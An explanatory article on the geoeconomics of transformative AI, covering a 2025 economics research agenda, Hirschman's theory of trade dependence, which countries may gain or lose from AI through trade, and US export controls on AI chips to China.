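# The geoeconomics of transformative AI: international competition, trade and the distribution of gains between countries

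## What does the research agenda ask about AI and relations between countries?

The geoeconomics of transformative AI is a young field of economics that studies how very capable AI would change trade, wealth and power between countries, and how governments might use a lead in AI to pressure one another. It draws on recent research into AI and economic growth and much older work on embargoes, sanctions and tariffs.

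*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists AI and relations between countries as one of nine "Grand Challenges" for economists. The other eight are growth, innovation, the distribution of income, the concentration of power, information, AI safety, human well-being and the transition to the new economy. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, published the agenda as a working paper in September 2025, and *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, published it in November 2026.

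Erik Brynjolfsson directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Ajay Agrawal teaches at the University of Toronto, and Anton Korinek is a professor at the University of Virginia. Cole (2026) reports in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* that Korinek also heads research on transformative AI at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. All three have some tie to the industry. Disclosures on the NBER website show that companies partly fund Brynjolfsson's lab and that Agrawal holds shares in technology firms.

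### How much growth counts as transformative

The November 2024 public draft of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, used a loose definition from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He calls AI transformative if it sets off a change as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution, in much less time. According to a November 2025 summary by the former IBM executive Irving Wladawsky-Berger, the 2025 working paper instead defines transformative AI (TAI) as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average.

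Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of all inputs combined. Nobody observes it directly. Economists take the growth of output and subtract whatever extra capital and extra labour can account for:

$$g_A = g_Y - \alpha\, g_K - (1-\alpha)\, g_L$$

Each g is a yearly growth rate, Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is TFP, and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Suppose output grows 3% in a year, capital 3% and hours worked 1.5%, and α is one third. Capital and labour then each account for one percentage point of the growth in output, and the remaining point is TFP growth.

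A quantity growing at a rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, so if TFP normally grows 1% a year, it doubles in about 70 years. At 3% it doubles in about 23 years, and at 5% in about 14. That would be very fast by historical standards, but far short of some other proposals, such as one yardstick in the draft of 30% annual output growth. The threshold also depends on the baseline, so an economist who thinks normal TFP growth is 0.5% would have to call AI transformative at 1.5%.

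The definition in Wladawsky-Berger's summary is also hard to apply to relations between countries because it doesn't specify a country. AI could meet the definition in one economy but not in another. If two countries start with equal productivity, and TFP then grows at 5% a year in one and stays at 1% in the other, the first will be about 2.2 times as productive as the second after twenty years. No such divergence appears in the national accounts so far. Korinek told Cole in September 2026, "From big macro perspectives, you can't really see AI anywhere yet."

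### Geoeconomics before AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use "geoeconomics" for the study of how a country turns its economic strength into influence over foreign governments and firms, through tools such as trade policy, investment and sanctions. Their wording is very close to that of *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025), a survey of how economists can model power. *Geoeconomics* (Mohr and Trebesch, 2025) defines the term more broadly, to include anything that links economics with rivalry for power. The difference matters for AI because, if AI makes one country much richer than its neighbour without anyone intending it, the balance of power between them shifts even though nobody has exerted influence in the narrow sense.

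Writers often credit the word "geoeconomics" to the strategist Edward Luttwak in 1990. The idea is older, and Clayton and colleagues date its modern form to *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) by the economist Albert Hirschman. Hirschman wanted to explain how Germany had used trade to pressure its neighbours before the Second World War. He argued that trade creates power when one side depends on it more than the other. If trade between a small country and a large one makes up half of the small country's commerce and 2% of the large one's, stopping it would ruin the small country with little harm to the large one. Because both governments know this, the large country may get its way without stopping any trade.

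Hirschman also built an index of how concentrated a country's trade is. One takes each partner's share of the trade, squares the shares, adds them up and takes the square root. A country with a single partner scores 1, and a country with ten equal partners scores about 0.32. (Competition authorities use a close relative, without the square root, to measure how concentrated a market is.)

Clayton and colleagues think of geoeconomic power as the ability to get a foreign firm or government to do something burdensome that it would otherwise not do. This differs from market power, which is the ability to charge more than a product costs to make. The demand could be to pay a high price, but it could also be to stop selling to a third country, hand over a technology or change a foreign policy. For example, a government uses geoeconomic power when it allows chip sales only if the buyer cuts ties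 with a rival, even if the chips are cheap. The central limit on this power in Clayton and colleagues' formal model is that the target gives in only as long as refusing would leave it worse off.

Geoeconomics also differs from mercantilism, the old doctrine that trade is a zero-sum contest over a fixed stock of wealth. Hirschman rejected that doctrine, as Adam Smith had, but he disagreed with Smith about dependence. Smith expected free trade to run through so many small channels that no single interruption would matter much, whereas Hirschman thought imbalances of power would survive free trade. He argued that the gains from trade can themselves make a country vulnerable to its partner, because the more it gains, the more it has to lose. The argument applies to AI with little change, since a country that rents good foreign AI at a low price becomes richer but also more vulnerable to losing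 access.

Economists then neglected the subject for decades, and from the 1970s most citations of Hirschman's book came from political science and other fields. Clayton and colleagues suspect that economists lacked the tools to make the argument precise, and that new institutions such as the International Monetary Fund made the problem seem to belong to the past. Hirschman himself had wanted countries to hand some of their economic sovereignty to an international body. The problem now looks current again. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, point to the United States, which shuts foreigners out of its financial markets and urges allies to restrict exports of essential technology, and to China, which threatens to restrict its exports of rare earths.

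### Four questions about security

The working paper's more detailed questions on geoeconomics number four in Wladawsky-Berger's summary, and the list here is the one he gives.

One question is how TAI will change the economics of deterrence and the balance of power among states. In the simplest model of deterrence, a government holds back if the value of the prize, multiplied by the chance of winning it, is less than the expected losses from attacking, including those from retaliation. AI could change any of these terms, and not all in the same direction. Cheap autonomous weapons would make attacks less expensive. Better surveillance might help an attacker find the missiles that the other side needs for retaliation, or it might help the defender see the attack coming. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, uses interviews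 with senior national security leaders to examine deterrence and the use of force, the resources behind national power, and how well states understand and adapt to a changing situation. Interviews are a reasonable way to find out which effects worry practitioners, but not to measure how large those effects would be.

The list also covers the stability of economic and military alliances and rivalries. Hirschman's argument applies almost directly here. An ally that relies on another country's frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) is in the position of his small trading partner, whatever the terms of their treaty. It might stay closer to its protector as a result, but it might also spend heavily to end its dependence. The London think tank Chatham House (2026) counts the pursuit of "sovereign AI", meaning AI under a country's own control, among the trends that could lead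 to an AI race with more than two serious contestants.

In cyber warfare, the economic issue is the relative cost of attacking and defending critical infrastructure, such as power grids and payment systems. Attackers gain if AI makes flaws cheaper to find than to repair, but defenders may gain instead if they can use the same AI to find the flaws first. The effect could vary a good deal between countries, because a government with old systems and few engineers may be slow to repair even the flaws it knows about.

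The remaining question is whether regulation can handle dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, without holding back growth. The two uses are unusually hard to separate in AI. A chip that helps to train a model for designing medicines can also help to train one for designing weapons. Compute, the processing power for training and running AI models, comes mostly from specialised chips, which customs officers can stop at the border. Open-weight models are harder to control because their developers publish the trained parameters. Anyone with enough compute can then run the model, and the release can't be reversed. Regulators therefore have to choose between burdening civilian users with strict rules and helping foreign armies with lax ones. Chatham House describes a boom in dual-use and defence technology and a blurring of the boundary between civil and military work,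 both of which are likely to make regulation harder.

These four questions fit oddly with the definition of geoeconomics before them. They mainly concern security, whereas Clayton and colleagues, who define the field in nearly the same words, expressly leave military issues aside. None of the questions is directly about how a country could turn a lead in AI into leverage over its trading partners, although the definition would lead a reader to expect one.

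### Trade and poorer countries in the 2024 draft

The November 2024 draft partly explains this. It called the challenge "Geopolitics" and split it into five parts. The part on military uses of AI already included all four questions above, in much the same form.

In another part of the draft, on trade and uneven productivity gains, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked when TAI would widen the gap between countries by favouring early adopters, and how far a country's existing industry, research base and policies would determine its gains from the technology. They also asked about the competitive position of emerging economies. In a separate part, they asked what states that lag in technology could do to avoid being marginalised, whether foreign aid or shared technology could narrow the gap, and how inequality between countries might affect migration and regional stability.

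On global governance, the draft covered the choice between central and decentralised regulation, the danger that countries would compete by offering laxer rules, and the influence of big technology companies over standards. The part on political stability covered surveillance, propaganda and unrest after job losses. Race dynamics, the pressure on rivals to put speed before safety because each fears coming second, appeared mainly under AI safety.

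The name of the challenge later became narrower, but its headline question stayed as broad as before, so the change doesn't show that the agenda dropped trade or poorer countries. The pseudonymous Japanese blogger himaginary (2025), in *転換的なAIの経済学のための研究計画*, copied out all 21 headline questions of the working paper. The only one under geoeconomics covers trade, inequality and global governance as well as security and political stability. Another, under the concentration of power, is about economic power ending up with a few companies or countries.

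The draft also proposes two international indicators for economists to watch. One is the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports relative to the price of its imports. A country might export bookkeeping services and import machines. If AI halves the price of bookkeeping while the price of machines stays the same, the country's terms of trade fall from 100 to 50, and it has to export twice as much bookkeeping to buy each machine. But if each bookkeeper can now handle three times as many accounts, and foreign customers buy all the extra work, the country can buy 50% more machines than before. A fall in the terms of trade is therefore a warning sign that economists have to read together with productivity.

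The other indicator is the gap in GDP per head between countries. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), puts Britain's GDP per head at roughly 5 times Mali's in 1800 and roughly 25 times Mali's today. British growth only had to be about 0.7 percentage points a year faster on average for the ratio to grow fivefold in some 225 years. If one country grew at 5% a year and another at 1%, the same increase would take about 41 years. This is not a forecast, since it assumes that the slower country's growth never speeds up.

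Both indicators are about who gets richer rather than who depends on whom, which is what Hirschman set out to measure. An index like his for imported compute, or for access to frontier models, would come closer to the subject the challenge was later named after.

### What the agenda leaves to other research

Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer no model or estimate of their own on geoeconomics, which is normal for a research agenda. Readers therefore cannot learn from it whether TAI would widen the gap between countries or how much leverage a lead in AI would bring.

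Some of the research the agenda asks for already exists. In March 2024 Brynjolfsson's lab published *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*, a white paper on what would happen to growth and to inequality within and across countries if automation went at least ten times faster. *The Global Transition*, an August 2026 study, divides more than 150 countries into 17 regions and lets each country decide every year whether to adopt its frontier automation technology. The timing of adoption is therefore a result of the model, which is useful to anyone concerned about countries that adopt late.

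*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets out three scenarios for growth up to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth. In the extreme one, GDP grows by 15% a year. This range shows how uncertain we are about the size of the gains that countries would compete over. The paper gives results for GDP, wages, the labour share and unemployment, but not for trade or for power between states.

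In 2025 Clayton and colleagues wrote that research on economic pressure still needed causal evidence on what threats achieve, quantitative models good enough for comparing policies, and models with more than one hegemon (a country strong enough to press its demands on others). The last gap is serious for AI because, according to Chatham House, the United States and China still dominate its development. A threat from either country to withhold chips or AI models is much weaker if the target can get a close substitute from the other.

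## Which countries would gain from transformative AI, and which could lose?

AI would shift income between countries through ordinary trade even if no government used AI to put pressure on another. A country gains when AI lowers the prices of its imports, and it can lose when AI lowers the prices of its exports. Its gains or losses also depend on who owns the AI and how quickly other countries learn to use it.

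### How gains and losses cross borders

The simplest way a country can gain from AI is through cheaper imports, which don't require it to use any AI itself. Suppose AI lets a foreign software company do the same work in fewer hours. If the company has competitors, its prices fall, and customers in the importing country can buy more with the same income. Some of those customers are firms, which may then lower their own prices.

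The same fall in prices hurts countries that sell what AI can now do cheaply. A call centre in Manila has to compete with chatbots and with call centres elsewhere whose staff handle more calls with AI's help. It can lower its prices or lose customers. Makers of labour-intensive goods such as clothes would face similar pressure if AI made robots good enough at sewing.

Take an invented country that exports services worth 100 a year and imports goods worth 100. AI cuts the price of its exports by 30% and the price of its imports by 10%. If it sells as much as before, it earns 70, while its former imports now cost 90. Another country, with the same amount of trade, exports a mineral whose price rises by 20% because data centres need it. The share of its former imports that each country can now afford is:

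$$\text{services: } \frac{70}{90} \approx 78\% \qquad\qquad \text{mineral: } \frac{120}{90} \approx 133\%$$

The service exporter would have to sell about 29% more to buy the same imports as before. If exports make up a fifth of its economy, the lost imports are worth about 4.4% of its income. The danger arises when AI lowers the world price and the country's own productivity doesn't rise enough to make up for it.

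When a bank in Ghana pays an American company for AI, the bank presumably gains, but the company's profit goes to its owners, few of whom live in Ghana. The same is true of the profits on the chips that run the model. Competition between AI companies would keep the fee close to cost and leave most of the gain with the bank, whereas a monopolist could raise the fee until the bank was barely better off.

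Finally, know-how can spread, for example when a shop copies the AI stock control system of a warehouse company it buys from, or when multinationals bring their methods to foreign subsidiaries. This can help a country that only buys cheap imports to produce more itself. But even when a technology reaches almost every country, their productivity may not converge. Imam and Temple (2026) argue in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* that access to AI matters less for catching up than a country's ability to use new knowledge well.

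### The argument that poor countries could lose ground

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) make the best-known pessimistic argument in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*. They warn that AI could reverse what poor countries have gained from globalisation over half a century. Those countries mostly sell cheap labour and natural resources. AI may reduce demand for both, while the profits from AI go to a few rich countries.

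In their model of labour-saving technology, the world makes its output Y from capital K and labour L:

$$Y = K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

The poor country owns only labour, so its terms of trade are simply the wage, (1−α)Y/L. Automation means a rise in α, the share of income that goes to capital. World output grows, which pushes the wage up, but labour gets a smaller share of it, which pushes the wage down. For a small rise in α, the wage falls if

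$$\frac{K}{L} < e^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Suppose α rises from one third to one half. With two units of capital per worker, world output grows by 12% and the wage falls by 16%. With ten units per worker, the same change raises the wage by 10%. These are the model's units, in which firms automate only if there is more than one unit of capital per worker. So the poor country can become worse off in absolute terms while the world gets richer, if capital per worker is low enough.

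Whether workers gain also depends on time. Automation makes capital more profitable, so people invest more, which raises wages again. If capital and labour are the only inputs and the long-run interest rate doesn't change, workers end up better off than they started. Korinek and Stiglitz find lasting losses for workers when they add an input that nobody can accumulate, such as land or minerals, whose owners may then take all the gains. They also consider a model with two kinds of labour, in which skilled workers gain at the expense of unskilled ones.

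The premise about labour is only partly right for current AI, which mainly affects office work. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation by generative AI, against 14.2% in high-income countries. However, a country's exports may be much more exposed than its average job. The five industries most exposed to AI, which include finance and IT services, make up nearly 30% of India's exports (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, *AI Meets Trade*, 2026).

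The premise about natural resources looks weaker. Korinek and Stiglitz expected AI to reduce demand for energy and raw materials on balance, although they noted that data centres use a lot of power. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* includes a projection that data centres will double their electricity use by 2030, and notes that developing countries produce several of the minerals used in AI hardware. Demand for these minerals helps copper exporters more than oil exporters, and Korinek and Stiglitz also expected oil and rare earths to fare very differently.

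The winner-takes-all premise rests on AI models being expensive to develop but cheap to copy. One firm can therefore serve a huge market, and a country that is home to such firms may become what Korinek and Stiglitz call a "superstar" country. Development is concentrated in a few economies, but prices have not followed the pattern expected under a monopoly. The World Bank reports that the price of output matching the quality of the first ChatGPT fell from about $20 to a few cents between 2022 and 2024. This is weaker evidence about the newest models, which have fewer close substitutes.

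The premise that has held up best is that a government can tax the winners and compensate the losers within its own country, but no institution can do this between countries.

### What *AI Meets Trade* estimates

Filippucci and colleagues, who work at the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and Harvard, estimate how much AI would add to incomes over ten years. They begin with productivity in each industry:

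$$\text{productivity gain} = \text{gain per task} \times \text{share of tasks exposed} \times \text{rise in adoption}$$

The productivity gain per task is 30%, a cautious estimate from experiments in which people used AI for work such as coding and customer service. If AI can help with half of an industry's tasks, and the share of firms using it rises by 40 percentage points, the industry becomes 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 6% more productive.

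These gains then feed into a model of world trade with 76 economies and 45 industries in each. In the model, prices fall where productivity rises, buyers switch towards cheaper suppliers, and workers move between industries within their country. In the three main scenarios, AI spreads as fast as earlier technologies did.

| Scenario | Earlier technology | Its adoption after ten years | Added income growth per year across OECD countries, in percentage points |
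|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Electricity | 23% | 0.03 to 0.4 |
| Medium | Computers and the internet | 40% | 0.1 to 0.95 |
| Fast | Mobile phones | 60% | 0.2 to 1.2 |

The slow scenario also assumes that AI can help with fewer tasks. In the medium scenario, incomes after ten years are about 1% higher in the country that gains least and about 10% higher in the country that gains most. Mexico and Colombia are near the bottom, and the United States, Switzerland and Luxembourg are near the top. Rich countries use more AI, and the services that AI affects make up more of their economies.

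Cheaper imports account for up to half of the total gain in Central and Eastern Europe and for even more in Latin America. But a country that leaves AI adoption to others would gain little, according to simulations by Filippucci and colleagues in which one country at a time goes without AI. The median OECD country then gains only 0.03 percentage points a year, because its firms lose sales at home and abroad to more productive foreign firms. Britain, with its large financial sector, and Israel, with its IT exports, each lose about 0.2 points this way. Norway and Australia also suffer, since buyers of oil and ore switch easily between suppliers.

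In a separate exercise, Filippucci and colleagues let know-how spread through trade, so that firms adopt AI faster if they buy inputs from countries that use more of it. The effect is small if AI spreads this way about as easily as patent data suggest inventions do. If the effect is six times as strong, Mexico's gain triples, and the gains of Chile, Costa Rica and Colombia rise by 40% to 90%. They chose the sixfold figure, rather than estimating it, so that adoption in those four countries would rise as much as in the EU members that benefit least.

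Every OECD country gains in all three main scenarios, but this is poor evidence against Korinek and Stiglitz because the model excludes much of what they worry about. It holds employment constant and leaves out the profits of AI companies.

The table also does not describe transformative AI. Filippucci and colleagues multiply the gains from productivity by 1.5 to allow for extra investment, so the highest figure in the table includes only about 0.8 points of productivity growth. If TFP normally grows by 1% a year, that makes 1.8%, well below the agenda's 3% threshold for transformative AI. The list of exposed tasks reflects what language models could do in 2023, with some allowance for software built on top of them and none for robots. Losses of competitiveness are small in the main scenarios partly because every country gets some productivity gain. When gains differ greatly between countries,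 the results depend more on assumptions about how readily buyers switch suppliers. Transformative AI could produce such differences, which would make the estimates of who loses less reliable.

### Poorer countries and the gap in AI use

Filippucci and colleagues publish results only for OECD and G20 economies, which include none of the poorest countries. In *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF paper, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) find that AI's effect on growth in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income countries. Better preparation and access would narrow the difference but probably not close it. Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues argue in *AI and the global productivity divide* that poorer countries may gain less because they have few knowledge-intensive services and their digital infrastructure is often inadequate.

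World Trade Organization economists are more hopeful about the total gains. They project that AI could raise world GDP by 12% to 13% by 2040, or roughly 0.8% a year, and trade by 34% to 37%, according to eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership. In the underlying model, by Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues (2025), AI lowers the costs of both trade and production. The four scenarios assume different degrees of catch-up by less-prepared economies, so the model can't be used to estimate how likely that catch-up is.

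These studies aren't fully independent evidence, because they rely on similar data. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (2025), which covers 56 economies, takes its measure of each industry's exposure from American data, and Filippucci and colleagues start from an American database of tasks. American data may misstate exposure elsewhere, since a bookkeeper in Dhaka, for example, may do quite different work from one in Dallas.

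Data on AI use are poor. For 2024, Filippucci and colleagues estimate that an average of 4% of firms in OECD countries used AI intensively in their core business, with about 0.2% in Mexico and 7% in Ireland. For India, their statistical method gives 0.04%, but some surveys suggest that Indian firms use more AI than American ones, so they also run their model with 9.3%, which is over 200 times higher.

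Estimates of AI adoption also depend on how the survey question is worded. In Europe, about 14% of firms used AI in some way in 2024, but only 3% used it in core operations. Differences in wording may explain why the World Bank reports both that adoption by firms in developing countries has surged to match the American rate and that these countries still lag. The gap is wider for complex uses than for simple ones. It will be hard to close where basics such as internet access are missing, and some 2.2 billion people in developing countries are still offline.

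### Call centres as an early test

Call centres are an obvious place to check whether AI is already taking export markets away from poorer countries. In October 2026, *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, put worldwide employment in the industry 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight and none of the earlier ones.

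The Philippines, one of the main exporters of such services, seems to show the opposite. According to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and had revenues of $40 billion. Recent figures show employment is still growing.

Both can be true, because the Philippine figure covers other office services besides call centres, and the worldwide decline began in rich countries, so the Philippines may be winning a larger share of a shrinking business. AI could help it do so. Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the agenda, found about a decade ago that automatic translation on eBay raised international exports by 17.5% (Fortune, 2026). The economist Emma Harrington suggests in the same article that labour also becomes easier to trade across borders when language is less of a barrier. But companies that need fewer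 staff may eventually bring the remaining work home.

Neither set of figures shows whether exporters are losing. Employment fell as chatbots spread, but that doesn't prove that chatbots caused the fall. Employment is also an incomplete measure, because a country can add workers while the price of an hour's service falls. Separate data on prices and volumes would be more informative.

### The optimistic case

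The World Bank says AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if they quickly improve their electricity, internet access, skills and institutions. This is a possibility rather than a forecast. Still, there is a good economic reason to expect large benefits in local services such as health care and education, which trade models treat only crudely. When AI improves a clinic or a school, no foreign competitor pushes down the price of its output, so the country keeps the gain.

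In a trial in Ghana, pupils who used Rori, a maths tutor that works by text message, gained roughly an extra year of learning at a running cost of about $5 per pupil. In a trial across 40 Kenyan health facilities, women with access to PROMPTS, a service that answers mothers' questions, learned more and sought care more often. PROMPTS uses a Swahili model that its developers adapted from Meta's open-weight Llama. An organisation can run an open-weight model on its own hardware, keep its data in the country and pay no fee per question, which also limits how much profit flows abroad.

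The World Bank acknowledges limits to AI's benefits. One tool for detecting diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the images that nurses took, because the clinics' lighting differed from that in its training data. Even the largest models do far worse in African languages than in English. Only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. The supply of open models is not guaranteed either, as their share of notable new releases has fallen steadily since 2020.

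### What could spread the gains more widely

Domestic adoption has the most numerical support. Filippucci and colleagues calculate that if every country used AI as much as the United States does, even those that benefit least would gain about 0.7 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year instead of 0.1. In *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026) find that reforms to raise productivity and skills speed up adoption in emerging economies, though adoption could also widen inequality within them. But adoption doesn't restore export prices. If every call-centre exporter uses AI, they all stay in business but receive a lower price for their services.

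A country could also protect some home production directly. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (Kranz, 2026) proposes that importers in chosen industries hand in certificates, which exporters earn and sell. The price of a certificate works like a tariff on imports and a subsidy on exports. Kranz designed the scheme for security of supply and thinks it may become particularly relevant with transformative AI. The scheme could keep a home industry in business, but consumers might pay more for imports.

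Taxes could in principle go further. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that much of what the winners gain is a windfall, so a government can tax it without discouraging useful work. But it is hard to settle which government can tax it when an AI company serves Filipino customers from servers in a second country and a subsidiary in a third owns the model. Suppose the company sells services worth 100 in the Philippines and has local costs of 20. If the subsidiary charges the local branch 75 to use the model, taxable profit in the Philippines falls from 80 to 5. The right charge is hard to determine because the company sells no identical model on an open market.

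This mobility also encourages governments to undercut one another's tax rates, because a company can move its profits or build its next data centre elsewhere. Existing data centres are easier to tax because they are tied to their land and power supply, but most of the profit may belong to whoever owns the model. Automation also reduces wages, which governments now tax most heavily, just when more people need support. If software replaces a worker in Manila, the Philippines loses the tax on the wage, and another country may tax the profit.

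Korinek and Stiglitz suggest dividing a multinational's worldwide profit between countries by a formula. If the formula used sales, a country with 2% of the company's sales could tax 2% of its profit, wherever its servers were. They also favour a global minimum tax on capital and some competition policy above the national level, since the authorities in an AI giant's home country have little incentive to protect customers abroad. Governments that benefit from the present rules would have to agree to all of this. Poorer countries would have more leverage if they negotiated as a group.

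Aid is easier to arrange, and some of it could be cheap. Adapting a model to a language with few paying customers may never be profitable, so a donor could do a lot of good by funding it. Making up for lost export income would cost far more. The hypothetical service exporter earns 70 and needs 90 to buy what it used to import, so it would need 20 a year in aid. Its trading partners could afford this, because they save 30 on services and receive only 10 less for their goods, which now cost them less to make. But nothing obliges them to pay, and Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that governments would find the political will.

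Korinek and Stiglitz point out that a universal basic income, which many people in the technology industry support, would have to cover everyone in the world to be truly universal. A more modest way to share the gains would be for companies or governments to promise part of any future windfall in advance, while nobody knows who will win and the promise costs little. A country has less reason to make such a promise as it gets closer to a decisive lead. Korinek and Stiglitz see one selfish motive for sharing that might remain: rich countries have profited from globalisation and would suffer if poorer countries turned against it.

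## Do export controls on chips preserve a lead over China?

US export controls have probably helped keep American AI companies far ahead of Chinese ones in compute. But smuggling and rented chips have undone part of the effect, and the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. Whether tighter controls would widen the gap depends largely on how fast China's own chip industry grows, which the controls may also affect.

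### What a threat to withhold chips can achieve

Since a target gives in only if refusing would leave it worse off, the most that anyone can demand depends on its outside option, which is what it would get if it refused and bore the consequences. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, set the limit at the gap between the two:

$$\text{largest concession} = \text{value with access} - \text{value without access}$$

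Suppose a country earns 100 a year with foreign chips and 70 without them. It will concede up to 30 a year to keep access to them, because conceding more would leave it worse off than going without. Once better domestic chips raise what it can earn without foreign chips to 90, it will concede at most 10, even if the foreign chips are as useful as before.

A small alternative supply can greatly reduce the main supplier's leverage. Clayton and colleagues argue that controlling 95% of an input gives far more power than controlling 85%. One reason is that a buyer puts its first chips to their most valuable uses. If earnings rise with the square root of the number of chips, a country that earns 100 with a full supply earns 32 with a tenth of it and 45 with a fifth. Making the first tenth at home therefore reduces the supplier's leverage by 32 points, while making the next tenth reduces it by only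 13.

This gives countries a reason to build factories that would otherwise lose money. In the example, a chip industry that raises the outside option from 70 to 90 saves the country 20 whenever someone makes the largest possible demand. If the industry needs a subsidy of 5 a year, it is worth having once the chance of such a demand in any year exceeds one in four. Clayton and colleagues find that countries move production home when they expect threats, and that promises of aid have a weaker effect because they don't change the outside option.

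All this concerns threats meant to win a concession, which work best if nobody has to carry them out. A government that withholds chips to slow a rival down wants the rival to lose the 30 every year, and its own suppliers lose the sales every year too. This aim also conflicts with winning concessions, because leverage requires China to keep depending on American chips, and the US can't threaten to withhold chips it already withholds.

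US policy towards China has mostly aimed to slow it down. Towards other countries, it relies on threats, such as cutting off a data centre in Malaysia from American chips unless it turns some Chinese customers away. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) explains why a powerful country may prefer to press foreign firms rather than their governments. A firm cares less than its government about how its compliance affects the rest of the economy, so it takes less to make the firm comply. But a government can sometimes influence firms that the powerful country can't reach.

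### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the main controls on 7 October 2022, covering advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them a year later, and since November 2023 companies headquartered in China have needed a licence even for chips they use elsewhere. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened the rules on chipmaking equipment and added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip.

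In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide, with easier terms for favoured countries. Allies and industry protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

US policy on which chips China may buy has changed direction several times. In April 2025 the government stopped sales of the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed for China, then allowed them again that summer. In December President Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200, with a 25% surcharge on sales. The H200 has 13 times the H20's computing performance, according to TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated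 that the January 2026 rule for these sales could permit up to a million chips, which, adjusted for performance, is about four times what China could make that year (IFP, 2026). But Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November.

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally also rent banned chips in another country legally. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, largely closes that route. Exporters of advanced chips need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply significant compute to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if the data centre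 takes on such customers later. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or face future restrictions. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, as Morrison Foerster explains. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second and scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. Running at 40% of their peak speed, that many chips would take over ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations and about a year to complete one of 10²⁵.

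Data centres that share work over a network count as one. A Chinese developer could presumably still rent several smaller, unconnected clusters, which would be poor for training one large model but adequate for running finished models or small experiments. The controls also leave a gap within the United States, where Chinese companies may legally build data centres and use them from abroad, according to Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

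The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. The rule gives Chinese chip designers fewer ways to have advanced chips made abroad. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions and tighter chip licensing.

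### How large the gap in compute is

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026 by the research firm Rhodium Group, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute that Chinese firms can use, including what they rent. It tests two policies. In one, Chinese customers rent chips through large American cloud companies. In the other, the US strictly enforces its controls and withdraws the H200 licences. Both scenarios assume that the government stops smuggling and unregulated renting.

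| Policy | US compute as a multiple of China's, 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent through American companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement therefore matters a great deal if China struggles to make chips, and much less if it succeeds. IFP had earlier projected a bigger contrast for 2026 alone. The United States would obtain 31 times as much new compute as China under a complete ban without smuggling, but less than 4 times as much if Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a more advanced chip than the H200. IFP's figures cover the compute added in one year and Rhodium's cover the total stock, so they don't contradict each other.

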